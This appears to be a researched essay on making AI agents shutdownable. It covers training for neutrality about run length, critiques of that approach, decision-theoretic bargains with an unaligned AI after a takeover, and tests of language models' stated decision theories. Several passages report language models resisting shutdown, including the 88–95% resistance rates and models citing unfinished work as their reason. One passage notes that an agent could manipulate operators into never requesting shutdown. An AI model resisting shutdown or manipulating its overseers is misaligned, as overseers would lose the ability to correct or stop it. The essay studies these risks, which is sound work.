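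An agent might resist shutdown by accident. For example, it could build a paperclip factory on top of its off switch because the site was convenient. Thornley suggests having several switches so that the agent is unlikely to block them all by chance. A reader of *Towards shutdownable agents*, an online account of experiments on the proposal, asked what happens if the agent builds other agents. According to the reply, POST alone guarantees nothing here, since creating helpers might be worthwhile at every trajectory length. But exact copies would also be neutral, and the original wouldn't use extra resources to postpone shutdown by hiding its helpers from people.

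### Training for neutrality

To train an agent to satisfy POST, researchers place it in the same environment many times and prevent it from remembering which lengths it chose before. They pay it less for choosing a length it has already chosen often. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, give the reward for collecting a coin of value c as

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

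Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, i is the number of the current round, and a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length as in this one. There are k lengths available, and m is the most coins the agent could collect at the chosen length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in the first two rounds. In the third round, the multiplier is 0.9 for another long run and about 1.11 for a short one. An agent that remembers earlier rounds could alternate between lengths, but one that doesn't does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting as many coins as it can.

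In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested the reward on simple agents in gridworlds, which are small maps divided into squares. They measured "usefulness" as the share of available coins the agent collects at its chosen episode length, and "neutrality" as how randomly it chooses that length, with a score of 1 when it chooses two lengths equally often. The agents learned to score well on both. Thornley and colleagues also proved that any policy that maximizes expected reward maximizes both scores.

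Cullen and colleagues next trained neural networks on 976 maps for 100 million steps, using two standard algorithms, and tested them on 200 new maps. Each map had a button that delayed shutdown. The agents scored about 0.74 on usefulness with both algorithms, and on neutrality they scored 0.75 with one and 0.77 with the other. Depending on the algorithm, they were 11% or 18% more useful on the new maps than agents trained only to collect coins, although those agents did better on the training maps. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices kept the agents from learning the training maps too closely.

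The updated account, *Towards shutdownable agents*, adds experiments on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers fine-tuned them on 2,048 written problems, each offering a good and a bad short run and a good and a bad long run. They then tested the models on 500 problems of the same kind and another 500 in which a model could make a long run more likely. Doing so always raised its expected score but lowered its score at each length, as resisting does in the example with runs worth 5 and 10.

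| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long run | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of problems in which paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0% |

The last two rows are more interesting because the models had trained only on choices between definite lengths, never on gambles. Training on POST seems to have made them more neutral, as Thornley's argument predicts. General randomness can't explain the result, since it would have moved the probabilities towards one half. But a neutral agent should never pay, and a model that still pays with a probability of 0.2 or 0.3 will do so often if it faces many such choices.

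The models differed on the control problems. When influencing shutdown brought a better score at every run length, Qwen favored it, as a neutral agent should. When influencing shutdown did not lower its score, Qwen was close to indifferent. Llama was reluctant in both cases, so it may partly have learned to avoid anything connected with shutdown. In an earlier version of the experiment, an even smaller Llama model could get a longer run by influencing a human overseer, and training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

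The researchers acknowledge that their agents and environments are simple. They also haven't yet tested whether trainers can instill POST more reliably than good values, the assumption that makes POST attractive as a fallback. Thornley gives plausible reasons to expect this. Trainers can easily see how long a run lasted, so they can reward the right behavior accurately, and POST is much simpler than human preferences.

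### Is the cost worth paying?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. In his example, an agent's run lasts two steps, but pressing a button adds three more and lets it collect two coins instead of one. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, while a neutral one presses it half the time, and would do the same if the longer run offered a thousand coins. The neutral agent still gets the maximum usefulness score, because the score compares it only with other policies on runs of the same length. Cullen and colleagues accept that the expected number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of "useful".

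Thornley's point about gambles partly answers this, since an agent in the wider world wouldn't choose at random between lengths. But it would still lose a lot by ignoring its influence over them. In the theft example, this reduces the user's expected gain from $100 to $3.

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes because they will be richer without paying, whether or not they go to jail for it. Thornley considers a similar case, in which a car owner refuses to pay $10 for protection that would make a smashed windshield much less likely. He replies that the refusal is a mistake only because the owner prefers an intact windshield, whereas a POST agent has no preference for a longer run. This shows that the agent is consistent, but its user may well prefer the longer run, so Thorstad's objection about performance stands.

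Whether the training is worth its drawbacks depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it. Thorstad argues that an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, and that an agent which cares about people would then want to stop. Thornley's proposal is for agents that turn out not to care enough about people. Thorstad thinks that those who expect such agents have not yet defended their assumptions. This seems a fair criticism of the claim that resistance is likely, but a fallback can be worth having despite some drawbacks, even when the failure it guards against is improbable.

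Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which current language models working through math problems learned that continuing would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable of the thirteen models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown almost eliminated the resistance in two of these but not in the third. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated it in three leading models by making the instructions clearer. These results suggest that much of the resistance came from models trying to finish their task.

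In another test, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (*ShutdownMod*, October 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded software work and gave seven models a way to check that each request was genuine. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the type of work. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, and no model complied every time. Failures were generally more common when models couldn't check a request, reaching nearly half of cases for one model. Some models gave unfinished work as their reason, even after confirming the request was genuine.

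These rates are low, but they were measured only for goals that came with the task, and a model with goals of its own might behave differently. Biyani and colleagues also point out that their test starts when a request arrives. An agent that had manipulated its operator into never sending one would count as fully compliant.

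## Whether an AI would repay those who could have left it uncreated

People who doubt that they could shut an AI down can still decline to build it. HonoreDB suggested that this might help them get an AI to serve its creators' intentions, because one that reasons like the one-boxers Prometheus made would repay its builders even after it no longer needed them. The argument goes like this:

1. Before people build or release an AI, they predict how it will treat them once they can't stop it.
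2. They go ahead only if they expect it to treat them well.
3. The AI is updateless, so it judges policies by a prior on which it might never have existed.
4. It values the worlds in which it exists, and a policy of treating people well makes those worlds more likely.
5. It therefore treats people well after they have built it, although by then nobody can make it do so.

Suppose the AI only wants paperclips and could turn everything within reach into them. Let that outcome be worth 1 and a world without the AI 0. People build the AI with probability α if its policy is to leave them a share s of the resources, and with probability β if its policy is to keep everything. Paying is then worth α(1 − s) and keeping everything is worth β, so the AI pays if

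s < 1 − β/α

If α is 90% and β is 10%, the AI will give up as much as 8/9 of the resources. If α is 60% and β is 50%, it will give up at most 1/6. If α and β are equal, it will give up nothing.

The limit also depends on v, the value the AI assigns to a world without it. The general condition is s < (1 − v)(1 − β/α). If the builders would otherwise create an AI that makes half as many paperclips, v is 0.5 and the limit falls from 8/9 to 4/9. Builders choosing among several AIs with much the same goal therefore have little to offer any of them.

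### Builders who can only guess

Nate Soares, who wrote the main paper on FDT with Yudkowsky, thinks people won't be able to offer this bargain. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, he imagines someone who fills both of Newcomb's boxes whatever she expects the agent to do. An FDT agent would then take both boxes. It takes one in the usual problem only because the prediction depends on its choice, not because it generally favors cooperation.

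Soares expects AI builders to resemble the person who fills both boxes. They guess that a mind they only partly understand has a 50% chance of giving them half the universe. An expected quarter of the universe sounds better to them than what the next team's AI would leave them, so they release it. But they would also have released a traitor that looked the same to them, so α equals β and the AI has no reason to pay.

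People who inspected many designs would probably approve well-meaning ones more often than treacherous ones. Soares replies that what matters to the AI is whether its own builders would have stopped it if it had been planning to betray them. The AI may be able to work this out from how they inspected it, and an updateless AI's policy can take such evidence into account. Betraying builders who looked in the wrong place doesn't make careful builders less likely to create the AI, unless the careful ones also object to an AI that betrays careless builders.

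He also argues that builders who could make the bargain wouldn't need it. They would have to predict an AI's distant future conduct from its code and specify what they wanted precisely enough for the AI to provide it. He thinks that with those skills they could build an AI that wanted good things. He concedes that this would take significantly more work, so there could be a period in which people can check an AI's intentions but can't yet choose them.

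One reader objected that Soares had refuted the hope for half the universe, but not the hope for between a millionth and a trillionth of it. The formula supports this distinction, because builders can get a trillionth if their chance of creating an AI that repays them exceeds their chance of creating one that betrays them by just over one part in a trillion. Soares answers that an AI could become extremely sure that its builders would have noticed nothing. To justify keeping even a single star system, it would need evidence equivalent to about 75 coin tosses, which he guesses a superintelligence could gather. For a trillionth of the universe, 40 tosses would be enough. The smaller bargain is easier to believe in, but nobody has a good way to estimate such tiny probabilities. The reader also warned that an AI willing to give people so little might still kill a great many of them in a conflict.

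Wei Dai pointed out in the comments that Yudkowsky, who had helped edit the post, had seemed to hold the opposite view in an old discussion. Yudkowsky had argued there that clever players should cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma even with simpler players, who would otherwise foresee the betrayal. This seems to imply that people should build the AI and that it should treat them well. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant players who could still simulate the others faithfully, and that he hadn't realized the discussion was about humans. Dai then quoted a passage in which Yudkowsky had discussed a game between Dai and a clever player.

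Another commenter argued that people can't yet make their decision to build an AI depend on how it will behave, but that if they could, the AI would be keen to trade. Dai said he was mainly making a historical point, and that Yudkowsky had been too optimistic about people's ability to predict such agents. The two therefore disagree less than it first appears, since both accept that the bargain could work if people could predict the AI well enough, and neither thinks people can do so now.

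A reader in the same comments suggested another reason for hope, which doesn't depend on prediction. If an updateless agent goes back to a prior so early that it doesn't yet know *which* agent it is, it might choose a policy that is good for people because it might have been one of them. The reader admitted that this idea could be crazy. It also requires a much earlier prior than the creation bargain does, and UDT doesn't specify how far back to go.

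### Creators with other aims

The formula for s does not include the creators' character. A company might check carefully that its AI will obey it and never ask whether the AI will harm anyone else. An updateless paperclip maker would repay this company as readily as a conscientious one, and would also repay a dictator who could predict it equally well. An AI that cared about the victims would count their suffering as a reason not to repay and might refuse, but the creation bargain was supposed to work for AIs that don't care about people.

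An AI known to repay its creator for its existence may also attract demands. Suppose it might have had any of 100 equally likely creators, of whom 80 would build it unconditionally and 20 would build it only if it would hand over half of what it gained. Counting the full gain as 1 for each possible creator, a policy of refusing every demand is worth 80, and a policy of agreeing is worth 80 + 20 × 0.5 = 90 if nobody else changes their behavior. But if the 80 unconditional creators find out and start asking for half too, agreeing is worth only 50. Agreeing is better only if fewer than 20 of the 80 start asking.

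Soares holds that FDT agents don't give in to threats, because agents that do will face more of them. By a threat he means a commitment to harm the AI, in a way that also hurts the one making it, in order to change the AI's behavior. His strong guess is that refusing works best against the mix of agents an AI would really meet. His rule is hard to apply to creators. A creator who has no use for an AI that won't repay them isn't making a threat by declining to build it. One who would gain from building it anyway, and holds back only to extract repayment, is closer to making one. After its creation, the AI may be unable to tell which kind of creator it had.

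An AI avoids this problem if it follows CDT, or if it follows EDT and updates on its own existence, because it then refuses all such demands, just as it would take both of Prometheus's boxes. Such an AI might still treat people well because it cares about them or expects to need them later.

| The AI's decision theory | Builders who guess | Builders who can check | Hostile creators who can check |
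|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
| EDT, after updating | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
| UDT or FDT | Pays nothing | Pays | Pays, unless a policy of refusing is worth more |

The last row is both good and bad for human safety. The creators who gain most from an updateless AI are those who can predict it best, and they may not be the ones with the best intentions.

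### Promises from worlds where people kept control

The table assumes that the AI is sure it isn't a simulation. If it has doubts, even a CDT agent may have a reason to treat people well, because its choice could affect what the simulators give it. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) traces this idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson and develops a detailed version.

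Suppose people succeed in building a superintelligent AI that shares their values, and eventually control a large part of the universe. Matolcsi proposes that they use a little of it to simulate civilizations on the verge of building AI. If an AI takes over a simulated world but leaves its people alive and free, and binds itself to keep doing so, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms the people, it can expect at most a server to run on.

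An AI that has just taken over the real Earth can't be sure that the world is real. Sparing people means giving up one planet if it is real and gaining ten if it is such a simulation. The AI should therefore spare them if its credence in being simulated is above 1 in 11.

That credence depends on how likely people were to keep control. Let h be the weight of the worlds where they did, and a the weight of the worlds where this AI took over. If the winners in the first group pay AIs like this one a total of T planets, a policy of sparing people is worthwhile when

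h · T > a

If h is 10% and a is 90%, the winners must give more than nine planets in total. As with Tomasik's short-lived copies, a CDT thirder reaches the same condition, but a CDT halfer may not. If h is 1% and each of 1,000 simulations yields ten planets, only the thirder spares people.

Several commenters objected that the number of simulations shouldn't matter, which is true for an updateless agent. Matolcsi agreed but still wanted to run many in case the first AI to take over reasons more like a CDT agent.

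Soares had already criticized weaker versions of the plan. In one, people promise to reward the AI out of the half of the universe it gives them. Keeping everything is worth 1 to the AI, while giving up half and getting back 1% is worth 0.51, so it keeps everything. In another, people promise to make simulated copies of the AI miserable if it doesn't cooperate, which Soares classes as a threat. Matolcsi accepts both criticisms. Under his plan, the AI gives people one planet instead of half the universe, and its reward comes from worlds that people already control. The plan is also meant to leave every simulated AI glad that it existed.

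In the comments, Soares focused on h. He pointed out that a 20% credence that people will keep control doesn't mean they keep it in 20% of the worlds that branch off from the present, if quantum mechanics produces such branches. The outcome may already be nearly settled, even though people don't know which way. If success would take 75 lucky quantum coin tosses, h is so small that the winners could hardly get the losers one star by giving up everything they owned. Matolcsi replied that if the odds were so firmly fixed, Soares's own work on AI safety could hardly change them, and he would do more good by buying malaria bed nets. Soares answered that he works for the sake of the worlds in which the outcome is still open.

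The two also disagreed about which winners would pay. Worlds that branched off long ago may produce winners much more often, but those winners would have many more lost civilizations to rescue. After a private discussion, Soares conceded that he had been wrong to think winners couldn't direct their payments to AIs that really existed. He still expected any rescue to come mostly from aliens buying records of human minds for their own reasons, and to be strange rather than pleasant.

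Future people might also refuse to keep the promise. Dai argued that nothing anyone does today can bind them, and compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all their future wealth on comic books. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well honor a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of their wealth on comic books. If the AI sees only an even chance that the winners will keep the promise, the offer in the example has to double from nine planets to 18.

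The AI may lose much more than one planet by sparing people, because doing so could slow its expansion. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts about one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach. Allowing for rival civilizations, he raises the possible loss to one part in 100 million. With h at 10%, the winners would have to give up just over 9 parts in 100 million, and Matolcsi thinks enough people would contribute to reach about 10 parts. With h at 1%, the winners would have to give up about 99 parts.

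Soares asks why other simulators should reward kindness to humans and not, say, the building of giant gold obelisks. Lucius Bushnaq added that an AI that had won could run its own simulations, which reward young AIs for pursuing their goals without regard for people. It would have far more resources for this if people had been unlikely to win. Matolcsi replied that people would give up much more than one planet to save Earth, whereas an AI that values all planets equally has no reason to offer more than they would. He also considers a successful human civilization the most obvious candidate for a simulator. That seems reasonable if the simulated world looks like Earth, though an AI's credence in it would still be largely a guess.

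Even if the plan worked, it would protect only the people who survived the takeover. Matolcsi accepts that an AI in a hurry might use weapons of mass destruction, because losing part of a ten-planet reward would matter little to it compared with the chance to control the universe. The winners would also give up planets they could have filled with good lives. Matolcsi thinks a total utilitarian, who adds up welfare, should reject the deal. He defends the deal as a way to honor the ordinary wish that one's friends and their children not die.

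### What language models answer

Researchers can at least ask existing AI systems which decision theory they favor. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, they found that models that were better at reasoning about decision theory, or more capable in general, were more likely to take one box.

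The set is now called DTBench. Epoch AI counts 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about attitudes. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives examples of both. One with a correct answer asks whether Alice, who is about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, should buy a sleep mask. One about attitudes asks whether someone should cooperate with an exact copy of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. Random guessing scores 40% on the questions with correct answers. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 98%. Leading models can therefore work out what each theory recommends, whichever theory they follow themselves.

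Most models tend not to favor CDT when asked for their own view. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, collected 5,760 answers, and on average 84% favored EDT. But the models it tested answered 94% of questions about EDT correctly and only 49% of those about CDT, so some of the preference may have come from misunderstanding CDT.

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* describes an informal early 2026 test of seven leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven took one box in Newcomb's problem and gave the thirder's answer to Sleeping Beauty. Six also chose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, as FDT recommends, and the seventh declined to give a personal answer.

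The tester then cut the prize in the opaque box from $1,000,000 to $1,001. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box is now worth about $991 and taking both is worth about $1,010, so the agent should take both under EDT and FDT as well as CDT. DeepSeek's model and Grok both calculated these figures, but only DeepSeek's model switched to taking both boxes. Grok still took one, which looks more like a fixed preference for one-boxing than an application of any of the four theories.

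Models can also give different answers to similar problems. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, which reports a test from June 2025, mentions early results in which models cooperated with a twin less often than they took one box, although the two problems have much the same structure. It also warns that the reasons a model gives may not be its real ones.

Some of the benchmark's questions measure more than decision theory. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* discusses one in which an assistant notices that a user's program will produce an agent that behaves more like CDT than EDT. Claude Opus 4.7 said all four times that the assistant need not warn the user. The benchmark counts this as a CDT answer, but it could just as well reflect a view about an assistant's duties.

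Whether an AI would repay its creators depends less on whether it follows EDT or CDT than on whether it updates on its own existence. A more relevant result in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* is that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as the correct theory in 100 out of 100 answers. An AI that acted on this view would repay builders who could predict it, but a model's stated view is weak evidence of what it would do with real power at stake.

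The main experiment in that work shows how training can change such views. The researchers had a Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, play prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Two cooperators got 1 point each and two defectors got 0. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. The researchers sampled 16 answers at a time and graded each by its average score against the other 15. With eight cooperators and eight defectors, each cooperator averages −0.07 and each defector 1.07, so training reinforces defection, even though all 16 would score 1 if they all cooperated.

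After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers changed from EDT to CDT and two changed the other way. The researchers chose a simple setting in which the effect would be easy to produce, and they don't know how strong it would be in ordinary training. But companies could unintentionally shift a model's decision theory while training it to compete with other agents.

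The new attitude also depended on how the question was worded. Kimi never called it irrational to cooperate with a twin before training, but did so in 18 of 20 answers afterwards. When the researchers instead asked whether LessWrong, a forum where many users favor one-boxing, recommends irrational behavior in the same problem, Kimi answered no every time, before and after training.

An AI's statement that it follows FDT gives builders little help in checking whether it would keep a creation bargain, because an AI that planned to repay nothing could say the same.
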